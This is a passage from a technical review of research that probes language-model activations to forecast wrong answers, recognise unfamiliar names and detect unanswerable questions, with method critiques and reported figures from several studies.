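On GSM8K, every method was near chance, with all 18 AUROCs (six models and three methods) between 0.499 and 0.601. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction does not carry over to mathematical reasoning. But their prompt asked for the final number with no written steps, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, so the result may not hold for models that write out their working. A direction trained on GSM8K did better, and Lugoloobi and colleagues get useful forecasts from probes trained on mathematics. When trained on trivia alone, the P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues was also far better at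 ranking arithmetic questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly than at ranking word problems.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report that the signal is strongest in their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. It has the highest AUROC on TriviaQA and Medals, but it only ties with Mistral 7B, a model a tenth of its size, on Cities and ranks fifth of six on birth years. The next largest model has 32 billion parameters, so the evidence that size strengthens the signal comes mainly from one model.

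### How much the wording gives away

On TriviaQA, the text-only predictor beat the direction by about 0.05 for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the six models' activations. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained boosted decision trees, a more flexible classifier, on the same embeddings, and these beat the direction on TriviaQA for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. The text of the question is the better input for someone who has tens of thousands of graded trivia answers and only needs forecasts on more trivia.

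A question's wording may predict so well whether the model will answer correctly because it reveals the topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to model size and to how common the topic is. A predictor trained on enough questions can learn which topics are common without using the model's activations.

On new kinds of factual question, the direction beat the text-only predictor in 17 of 18 comparisons across birth years, cities and medals, by as much as 0.22. The exception was Medals for Qwen 2.5 7B, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the direction was the strongest method on that dataset. On arithmetic, the text-only predictor scored below 0.5 for five of the six models, so it tended to rank the questions backwards.

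Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own competence that the wording lacks. But the two predictors differ in training method as well as input. The direction is computed from only two averages, while logistic regression adjusts 3,072 weights to fit the trivia questions, and a closer fit to the training questions can transfer worse. For example, the decision trees, which used the same embeddings as logistic regression, beat it on TriviaQA for all six models but lost to it in all 18 comparisons on the other factual datasets. A difference-of-means probe trained on the embeddings would be a fairer comparison and would help show whether the activations really contain information that the wording lacks.

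### Moving a probe to new questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a direction on each of the other datasets. These directions forecast errors reasonably well on their own datasets, but some failed on others. The direction trained on TriviaQA transferred best, probably because TriviaQA's questions cover so many subjects. The Medals questions all have the same form, so a direction trained on them might capture, for example, that questions about early Games are harder than those about recent ones, which wouldn't help forecast errors on questions about cities.

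The directions from the small datasets were also mostly close to right angles to each other, with cosine similarities near 0. Those from Cities and Notable People were more alike and closer to the TriviaQA direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of the directions reflect cues particular to one dataset rather than correctness in general.

The angles between directions are weaker evidence than the failed transfers that a direction misses what makes another dataset's questions hard. Suppose three questions have the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both rank the questions in the same order because the two entries rise together. Orthogonal directions can therefore make the same forecasts. A failed transfer does show that the direction misses something, because it ranks the other dataset's questions badly.

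Even a direction that ranks new questions well can fail as a yes-or-no classifier. On Cities, the trivia direction for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but with a threshold chosen on trivia, its accuracy was 0.500, no better than chance. A direction and threshold trained on Cities reached an accuracy of 0.774. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, the trivia direction and threshold gave an accuracy of 0.520, while training on arithmetic gave 0.943. This is probably because scores on the new dataset are all higher or lower than on trivia, so most of them fall on one side of the threshold. Anyone using the forecast to make decisions would need some graded answers to the new kind of question to reset the threshold.

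In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) found weaker transfer in Gemma 3 4B, which is smaller than any of the six models above. They trained logistic regression probes on the last prompt token's activation, using about 420 graded questions from each of nine medical and five reading-comprehension collections. The average AUROC on medical questions was 0.624 when the training and test questions came from the same collection and 0.558 when they came from different ones. On reading comprehension it fell from 0.759 to 0.709. Probes trained on one of these two types of question performed at chance on the other.

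Values for individual pairs of medical collections ranged from 0.378 to 0.808. Some of that spread must be noise, because two test sets contain only eight wrong answers each. Grading is also harder than for birth years, since a second language model had to compare the medical answers with the references.

A probe trained on eight medical collections and tested on the ninth had an average AUROC of 0.627. Jafar and colleagues then limited the probe to 250 of the 2,560 entries in each activation. The AUROC rose to 0.689 with their best method of choosing entries and to 0.678 with random choices, so most of the gain came from having fewer weights to fit. This may also partly explain why the simple trivia direction transfers better than the text-only predictor.

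Probes that read the model's answer before judging it also make errors. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* that such probes, when trained on TriviaQA, transferred unevenly to questions about obscure entities.

### Correctness or confidence

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt urged them to answer in a set format. These replies counted as wrong, but the questions that received them scored lower than those the model tried to answer and got wrong, at the far negative end of the direction. If the direction tracked only correctness, both groups should have scored about the same. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction also represents confidence, and that a model declines to answer only when its confidence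 is very low.

The way they trained the probe may explain part of this result. Let *r* be the share of wrong answers that are "I don't know". Let *μ_IDK* be the average activation for those questions and *μ_att* the average for the failed attempts. The average for all wrong answers is then *μ₋ = r μ_IDK* + (1 − *r*) *μ_att*, and the direction is:

*w = μ₊ − μ₋ = (1 − r)(μ₊ − μ_att) + r(μ₊ − μ_IDK)*

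The second term points away from the "I don't know" questions, so training lowers their scores somewhat, and more so if *r* is large. Leaving these questions out of the training data would be a cleaner test. A very low score could also partly reflect that the model is already about to write "I" where the answer should be.

The most extreme scores for Mistral 7B on birth years also seem to reflect confidence. Among its correct answers, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, and those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith scored lowest. The answer about A. A. Milne was among the highest-scoring wrong ones. One of the lowest scores went to a question about "Victoria", a member of a German royal family, to which the model replied "I don't know". Several royals share that name, so doubt was reasonable. In these few examples, the score seems to follow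 how well known the person is more closely than whether the model gives the right year.

The direction predicted correctness better than the confidence models stated in words, for all six models on all four factual datasets. In several cases, the AUROC for stated confidence was within 0.002 of 0.5, as happens when a model gives nearly every question the same percentage. The direction had an advantage, though, because it was learned from tens of thousands of graded answers. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.835 for the direction. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models state better-calibrated confidence after solving a problem than before.

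Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B's activations at the last prompt token. One predicted the model's success rate over 50 answers per question, and the other predicted the confidence it would state as a percentage. On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variance in its target and the second explained 85%. Yet the cosine similarity between the probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

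Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. The low cosine between the two probes' directions may overstate how separate they are, because orthogonal directions can still produce similar forecasts. The probes were also trained on different prompts, one for an answer and the other for a confidence rating. When Miao and Ungar computed both directions from the confidence prompt, using differences between averages, the cosine rose to 0.26 at one layer. It fell as low as −0.63 with a single prompt for both an answer and a rating.

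Confidence that predicts abstention may also differ from confidence that predicts correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. A direction that picks out "I don't know" replies may therefore not be the best one for detecting wrong answers.

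### Single facts about familiar names

If the score only reflects how well known a person is, it should not distinguish a fact the model can recall about that person from one it cannot. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) looks at individual facts about footballers, films, cities and songs. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, recalled at least one fact and missed at least one other for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in the dataset, differences that a single label for each entity would hide.

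The prompts are unfinished statements, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". The labels come from how the model ranks possible next tokens, not from grading a written answer. A fact counts as known if more of the correct answer's tokens are in the model's top 500 than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse holds. For Gemma 2 2B, this gave 7,380 known facts and 7,268 forgotten ones. A linear probe on the last prompt token's activation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.896 on test facts and an accuracy of 0.820, compared with 0.509 for the baseline.

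These figures do not measure how well the probe forecasts wrong answers. A director's name could be the model's 400th choice and still count as known, although the model would almost certainly write something else. The data also leave out facts between the two extremes, which makes the rest easier to separate. The labels may also depend on the type of answer. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a model about to write a year will rank all ten digits highly, so the fact will count as known whatever year the model would have written. Tamoyan and colleagues removed templates whose wording revealed the label, as well as some attributes such as city coordinates, but a probe could still gain accuracy by detecting the kind of fact requested.

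The result also doesn't show how well the probe detects knowledge of single facts. A probe that only measures familiarity with the name would do well on the nearly half of entities that are entirely known or entirely forgotten. Testing it on only the mixed entities would show whether it does more than that.

The probe still worked after small changes to the prompt. Its accuracy was 0.802 with single quotation marks around the name and 0.791 with an irrelevant sentence about a cat at the start. Accuracy fell to 0.756 when a question came before the statement, and to 0.650 when the prompt began with other facts about the same entity. Real conversations often include such facts, so a probe trained on bare questions may be less accurate there than in testing.

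Tamoyan and colleagues also tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models built for studying the effects of scale. The AUROC was 0.551 at 70 million parameters, 0.842 at 1.4 billion, 0.857 at 6.9 billion and 0.846 at 12 billion, so it was near chance for the smallest model and changed little beyond 1.4 billion. Tamoyan and colleagues emphasise the gain in accuracy over the baseline, and this rises steadily with size from zero to 0.120. But the baseline itself falls from 0.822 to 0.674, because the larger models have a more even mix of known and forgotten facts. The lower baseline gives their probes more room for improvement.

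## Recognising names the model does not know

If a person's name never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no facts about that person to recall, and the activation at the name often reflects this. In "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the activation at "Brown" does not depend on "born", because that word comes later. A score computed from that activation can therefore measure how familiar the name is, but not whether the model can recall the birth date.

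### Features for known and unknown names

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them are active only on text with a recognisable property, such as a particular topic.

Ferrando and colleagues searched for features that separate known from unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted the model for attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They used the model's answers to decide which names counted as known.

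They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

*separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it*

A feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To find unknown-entity features, Ferrando and colleagues instead subtracted the known fraction from the unknown one. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a feature that responds only to famous cities would rank low. They also dropped features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

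As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and its known-entity feature on 6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. Gemma's unknown-entity feature therefore missed nearly half of the songs, although the model may have seen some of the titles before as ordinary phrases or names of older songs.

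These features might also respond to how predictable a token is, since the tokens of a famous name are easier to guess from the ones before them. Ferrando and colleagues reject this explanation because the features' activity hardly correlates with token probability in web text. The correlation for Gemma 2 2B's known-entity feature was 0.067. But this feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and such a rare feature can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all of them. For a feature that is simply on or off, and on for a share *f* of tokens, the correlation is:

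*r = √(f(1 − f)) × (gap in average token probability) / (standard deviation of token probability)*

With *f* = 0.006, the square root is 0.077, and a correlation of 0.067 would mean a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations, so the known-entity feature may well respond partly to predictability. The unknown-entity feature had a correlation of zero, though Ferrando and colleagues also found somewhat lower probabilities on the tokens that activate it.

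### Steering a model towards refusal or invention

A feature can separate known from unknown names without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat versions of the models, which developers train to decline some questions that they lack the information to answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added a feature's direction *d* to the activations at the end of the name and at the template tokens after the question:

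*h_new = h + αd*

Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question, while adding the known-entity direction made it refuse slightly less often than usual. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, who does not exist, but it invented an answer when the known-entity direction was added. Steering toward the unknown-entity direction made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player.

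Ferrando and colleagues set the steering coefficient α between 400 and 550, which makes the added vector about twice as long as the activation itself. They also show results at a range of α values for Leo Barnhorst, a player the model does not know. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At α = 200 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at α = 800 it changed his name to Leo Barnhart.

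Removing a direction is a better test, because it does not push the activations far outside their normal range. Ferrando and colleagues edited every weight matrix that writes to the activations so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the base model, which suggests that chat training taught the model to refuse partly by reusing a signal that was already there. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

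The features also affect recall. Attention heads in later layers copy attributes from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, and in Gemma 2 2B these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name lowered this attention, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name raised it. A model steered towards "unknown" may therefore have less information to answer with, as well as a stronger tendency to refuse.

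Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, got larger effects with weaker steering in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. The steering direction was the average activation for well-known Polish athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. The added vector was about 13% as long as the activation when steering towards "familiar" and 39% when steering towards "unfamiliar". The table shows how often the model refused to say who an athlete was.

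| Athletes (42 of each) | No steering | Towards "familiar" | Towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | – |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | – |

Once it stopped refusing, the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Adding random vectors of the same length never caused a refusal and often made the output nonsensical. But Brzezinka added the vector at every position, including those in the answer, so the experiment does not show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on what it computes while reading the name.

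### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how a name leads to a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It uses attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of others on a particular prompt.

When the model had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it guessed pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The Anthropic researchers explain the difference between Batkin and a famous athlete as follows:

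1. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to refuse.
2. Any name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

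Batkin's name does not trigger step 3, so the model refuses to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for him, in one case chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features for Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' natural levels. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

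The same circuit may explain some invented answers, though the evidence is a single case. When a user asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same request about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the Anthropic researchers inhibited the "known" features strongly enough, the model refused. They think the model recognised the name and answered without having the fact.

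In a test on Polish people and cities, Brzezinka found no refusals in 1,600 answers each from Qwen3-14B and two models with extensive Polish training, Bielik-11B and PLLuM-12B, so refusal can't be the default in these models. Yet probes on their activations separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.79, so spelling may explain part of the probes' performance, but not all of it. Gemma-4-12B did refuse, in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about cities, so its refusals depend on the type of entity as well as on familiarity. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also reports that some models often decline to describe a little-known person, while others always produce a confident biography.

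Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describe a circuit in ten open models that is nearly the reverse of the Anthropic one. Components in earlier layers push towards answering, and later ones push towards abstaining, often too weakly to stop the model from answering. The researchers tested unanswerable questions instead of unknown names, so both accounts could be right.

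### Estimating how much a model knows about a subject

A model can also know a little about someone. Five months before Ferrando and colleagues published their features, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, had used the activations on a name to estimate how much a model knows about the subject. Their probe, KEEN, does not read a question at all. The model reads "This document describes" followed by the name, and KEEN takes the activations at the name's last token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. It scales each entry to lie between 0 and 1 and averages the three vectors into one, *z*:

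*score = σ(θ · z)*

Training adjusts the weights *θ* to bring the score close to the share of questions about the subject that the model answers correctly. Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects with an average of 5.3 questions each. On new subjects, the correlation between the score and the model's accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68 across six models, from GPT2-XL to Vicuna 13B. A correlation of 0.64 explains about 41% of the variance in accuracy. Some of the remaining variance must be noise in the labels, because accuracy measured on about five questions has a standard error of up to 0.22.

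The number of Wikipedia page views, a common measure of fame, had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw page views are a weak baseline, though, because a few subjects have enormous numbers. In a second task, Gottesman and Geva predicted the share of correct claims in biographies that the models wrote. For Vicuna 13B, the correlation was 0.66 with KEEN and 0.37 with raw page views, but a thresholded logarithm of the page views raised the 0.37 to 0.65. On the short questions, KEEN beat this improved measure for every model.

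KEEN's score seems to follow what a model has stored more closely than what it will answer. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Without retraining the probe, they found that accuracy on those subjects rose by 0.16 on average and the score by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores hardly changed. In 85 cases chosen for this mismatch, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49, about twice the new accuracy. When Gottesman and Geva made the subject's activations skip most of the later layers, accuracy returned almost to its old level, so the model still had the facts stored.

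Later work suggests that training data affects how well a model distinguishes degrees of familiarity. Brzezinka trained probes to separate popular Polish names from invented ones and checked whether the probes' scores for real names rose with their page views. The rank correlation was 0.57 for Bielik-11B and 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version of it trained further on Polish text.

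### A familiar name and a missing fact

KEEN might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly. As Gottesman and Geva point out, this figure does not show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

A model can recognise a name and still know very little about the person. In an earlier paper, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Bielik models to say in one sentence who each of 42 famous Polish athletes was, five times per athlete. At every size, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, a probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. The table shows for how many athletes all five answers were correct.

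| Model | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict grader sometimes failed an answer because a length limit had cut it off. The lenient grader allowed for this but still rejected invented achievements. The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The four models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes.

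Unless the prompt states the request before the name, a signal about the requested fact has to come from a token after the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, at a template token after the question. They left out questions that the model refused, which excluded basketball players from the test because the model refused almost all questions about them. They then searched for features whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best one had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on reports of missing information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

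### Errors that resemble recall

Reading the whole question may not be enough if the model produces wrong answers in the same way as right ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association helps a model say correctly that he studied in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. The paper calls this kind of error an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination is a guess based on little or no information about the subject, such as a birthplace for someone the model has never read about.

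To separate associated from unassociated errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Their prompts asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

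The table shows how well four predictors separated correct answers from each kind of error for this model. The probe on the name uses the same kind of activations as KEEN.

| Predictor | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

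The prompts had the form "The name of the father of [subject] is", with the request before the name, so the activation at the name could already reflect which fact the model had to supply. Word order therefore does not explain the poor results for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues tested the last-token probe only at the final layer, which is rarely the best, so it might do better at another layer.

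Associated errors are more common for famous people. They made up 1% of all answers about the least viewed third of subjects and 14% about the most viewed third. Unassociated errors, which probes detect well, made up 94% and 34% respectively. Almost three in ten errors about the most viewed subjects were therefore associated errors, which probes don't detect as well.

Training a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to decline a question with an associated error than one it had answered correctly. Training it to decline questions with associated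 errors instead raised its refusal rate on such questions to only 33%.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. Part of this result follows from how they label errors. They call an error associated only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, and unassociated only if it does not. A probe that measures only this dependence would therefore do well on one kind of error and badly on the other. They acknowledge this for their measurements of attention. As independent evidence, they report that disrupting the activations at the name or at the last token affected associated errors about as much as correct answers.

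The cut-off also makes the 16% hard to interpret. Many correct answers must fall below the average, and an error that resembles them counts as unassociated, so the share of errors that look like ordinary recall could be higher than 16%. Brzezinka cites the work as support for treating the signal as familiarity, not truth. Tamoyan and colleagues' success in separating known from forgotten facts seems to contradict this view, but their labels did not come from written answers, so their probe may never have had to detect a confident error about a famous person.

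## Detecting questions that cannot be answered

No model can answer a question if the supplied passage lacks the answer, the question has no settled answer, or it rests on a false premise. Such questions differ from those a model gets wrong only because it never learned a fact, such as an obscure footballer's birth year. Whether a question is unanswerable in this sense doesn't depend on the model, so researchers can train a probe to detect it without generating or grading answers. But the probe may learn only how unanswerable questions tend to be worded, so high accuracy means little unless the answerable questions are worded similarly.

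### When the passage lacks the answer

The standard dataset for missing answers is SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) describe in *Know What You Don't Know*. They paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that a Wikipedia paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty that banned hunting some whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, and a careless reader might give the name of the act. For both people and the systems of the time, these plausible answers made up about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the "unanswerable" questions and found that 7 were answerable.

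Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave the first evidence that a model's activations can show that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it confidently. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. To make unanswerable examples from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, they paired a search with the most similar paragraph that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, so they made some unanswerable by replacing at least one of the necessary paragraphs.

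They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged):

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

The table shows the F1 of one of the models, Flan-UL2. The last row is the F1 from flagging every question, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
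|---|---|---|---|
| Model declines, normal prompt | 46.3% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Model declines, prompt with a hint | 92.3% | 83.9% | 67.3% |
| Linear probe, normal prompt | 90.4% | 87.3% | 78.3% |
| Flag everything | 66.7% | 81.6% | 57.4% |

With a normal prompt, the model answered nearly all the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, yet the probe detected many of them. On Natural Questions, the probe did only slightly better than flagging every question, because 69% of the test questions are unanswerable. Slobodkin and colleagues compare their probes with others trained on the model's initial embeddings, before any layer has mixed in information from other tokens. Those probes never exceeded 48.4%, worse than flagging every question, so they are too weak a baseline.

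The hint was a statement that the model could reply "unanswerable". It helped a lot, but it also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by 7.1% on average. The probe worked about as well without the hint, as its F1 changed by less than 2 points in eight of nine cases.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained the probe on the last layer's activation for the first generated token, which they describe as a state from before the model decodes its answer. This activation is so close to the output that the probe could simply be detecting that the model is about to write "unanswerable". That can't explain the results on MuSiQue with the normal prompt, where the models rarely declined to answer.

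They also tested whether Flan-UL2 uses this information. They edited the activation so that no linear classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and the model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1% to 31.2%. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. The model therefore seems to rely partly on this information when it declines to answer, though it still often answers questions that its activations mark as unanswerable.

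### Finding a single direction

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for one direction that would work across datasets. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B with the three datasets above and RepLiQA, whose documents do not appear on the web, so a model can't answer from memory. From each dataset they took 4,000 questions, half of them unanswerable: 1,200 to compute directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. The method has four steps:

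1. **Compute candidate directions.** For each layer and each template token after the question, take the difference-of-means direction from answerable to unanswerable questions.

2. **Select one by its effect on the model.** Add each candidate to the activation at its own layer and token, and measure the probability *πᵢ* that the reply to validation question *i* begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". Keep the candidate with the highest average log-odds over the *K* validation questions:

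   *steering score = (1/K) Σᵢ log(πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ))*

3. **Project.** Score a new question by how far its activation, at the chosen layer and token, lies along the chosen direction.

4. **Set a threshold.** Flag the question if its score exceeds the threshold that comes closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms. This threshold minimises:

   *√((1 − recall)² + (false alarm rate)²)*

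In step 2, if the probability of "un" is 0.1 for a question, its log-odds are −2.2. A candidate direction that raises the probability to 0.9 raises the log-odds to +2.2. The selected direction came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and from layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma. It nearly always came from the last prompt token.

Most researchers pick the layer where a probe classifies best. Lavi and colleagues instead pick the direction that most increases abstention, which may help avoid directions that capture only a quirk of the dataset. However, they add each candidate at its full length, so the intervention is stronger at layers where the two averages are farther apart.

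The direction detected 83.6% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma on the dataset it came from. A logistic regression classifier trained on the activations detected 87.0% and 86.4%. On unseen datasets, the classifier's recall fell by 30.2% on average and the direction's by 7.4%.

Recall does not measure false alarms, though, and these were sometimes very common. The table shows the results when Lavi and colleagues applied Llama's SQuAD 2.0 direction to each dataset, first with the SQuAD threshold and then with a threshold reset on 800 labelled questions from the new dataset.

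| Test dataset | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged | Unanswerable, threshold reset | Answerable, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 80.3% | 14.8% | – | – |
| RepLiQA | 90.5% | 7.1% | 92.0% | 9.1% |
| Natural Questions | 84.7% | 32.9% | 78.7% | 23.9% |
| MuSiQue | 97.9% | 83.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |

On MuSiQue, the direction flagged almost every unanswerable question because it flagged almost every question. In the reverse test, which applied the threshold from MuSiQue to SQuAD, it flagged only 18.5% of the unanswerable questions. Lavi and colleagues also compare the methods by an F1 averaged over both classes, which penalises false alarms. By this measure, the direction scored 1.8 to 11.9% higher than the classifier on three of the four unseen datasets, but 8.4 to 12.2% lower on MuSiQue.

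Resetting the threshold brought the direction to within 2.6%, on average, of directions computed from the test dataset. The ranking therefore transfers much better than the threshold, as it did for the trivia direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Llama's Natural Questions direction was an exception and still flagged 71% of answerable MuSiQue questions after the reset.

When Lavi and colleagues used extra labelled questions to reset the direction's thresholds, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 21 of 24 transfers, up from 14. They did not reset the classifier's threshold, so some of this advantage may come from the extra questions.

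Mislabelled test questions also lower the measured accuracy. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's errors on SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, and found that in 26 the label was wrong. For instance, the question "Where is the ileum located in the body?" had the label "unanswerable", although the passage says the ileum is the last part of the small intestine. They blame the direction for 53 of the errors. The rest involved bad grammar, a missing title, or an answer that was in the passage but not clearly linked to the question. (They did not check the questions that the direction got "right", some of which must also have wrong labels.)

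### Do sparse-autoencoder features transfer better?

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without answerability labels, so a feature for missing information might depend less on one dataset than a trained probe does. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma 2, using 2,000 SQuAD questions to search for features that predict answerability. On new SQuAD questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate and a linear probe about 90%.

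Heindrich and colleagues then tried the features and the probe on four other kinds of question, with inconsistent results. Several features and the probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable cases contain an undefined variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of passage questions, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. They found good features for some of the other datasets, but these were not the ones the search on SQuAD had picked, so someone without labelled examples of the new kind of question would not have known which features to use.

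The probe did badly on the fourth set, where each question is about a celebrity's age. Every article describes the person only as a great actor, and the question counts as answerable if the actor is real. The set therefore tests whether the model recognises a name, and there is no strong reason to expect a probe for missing information to detect that.

### Steering a model towards abstention

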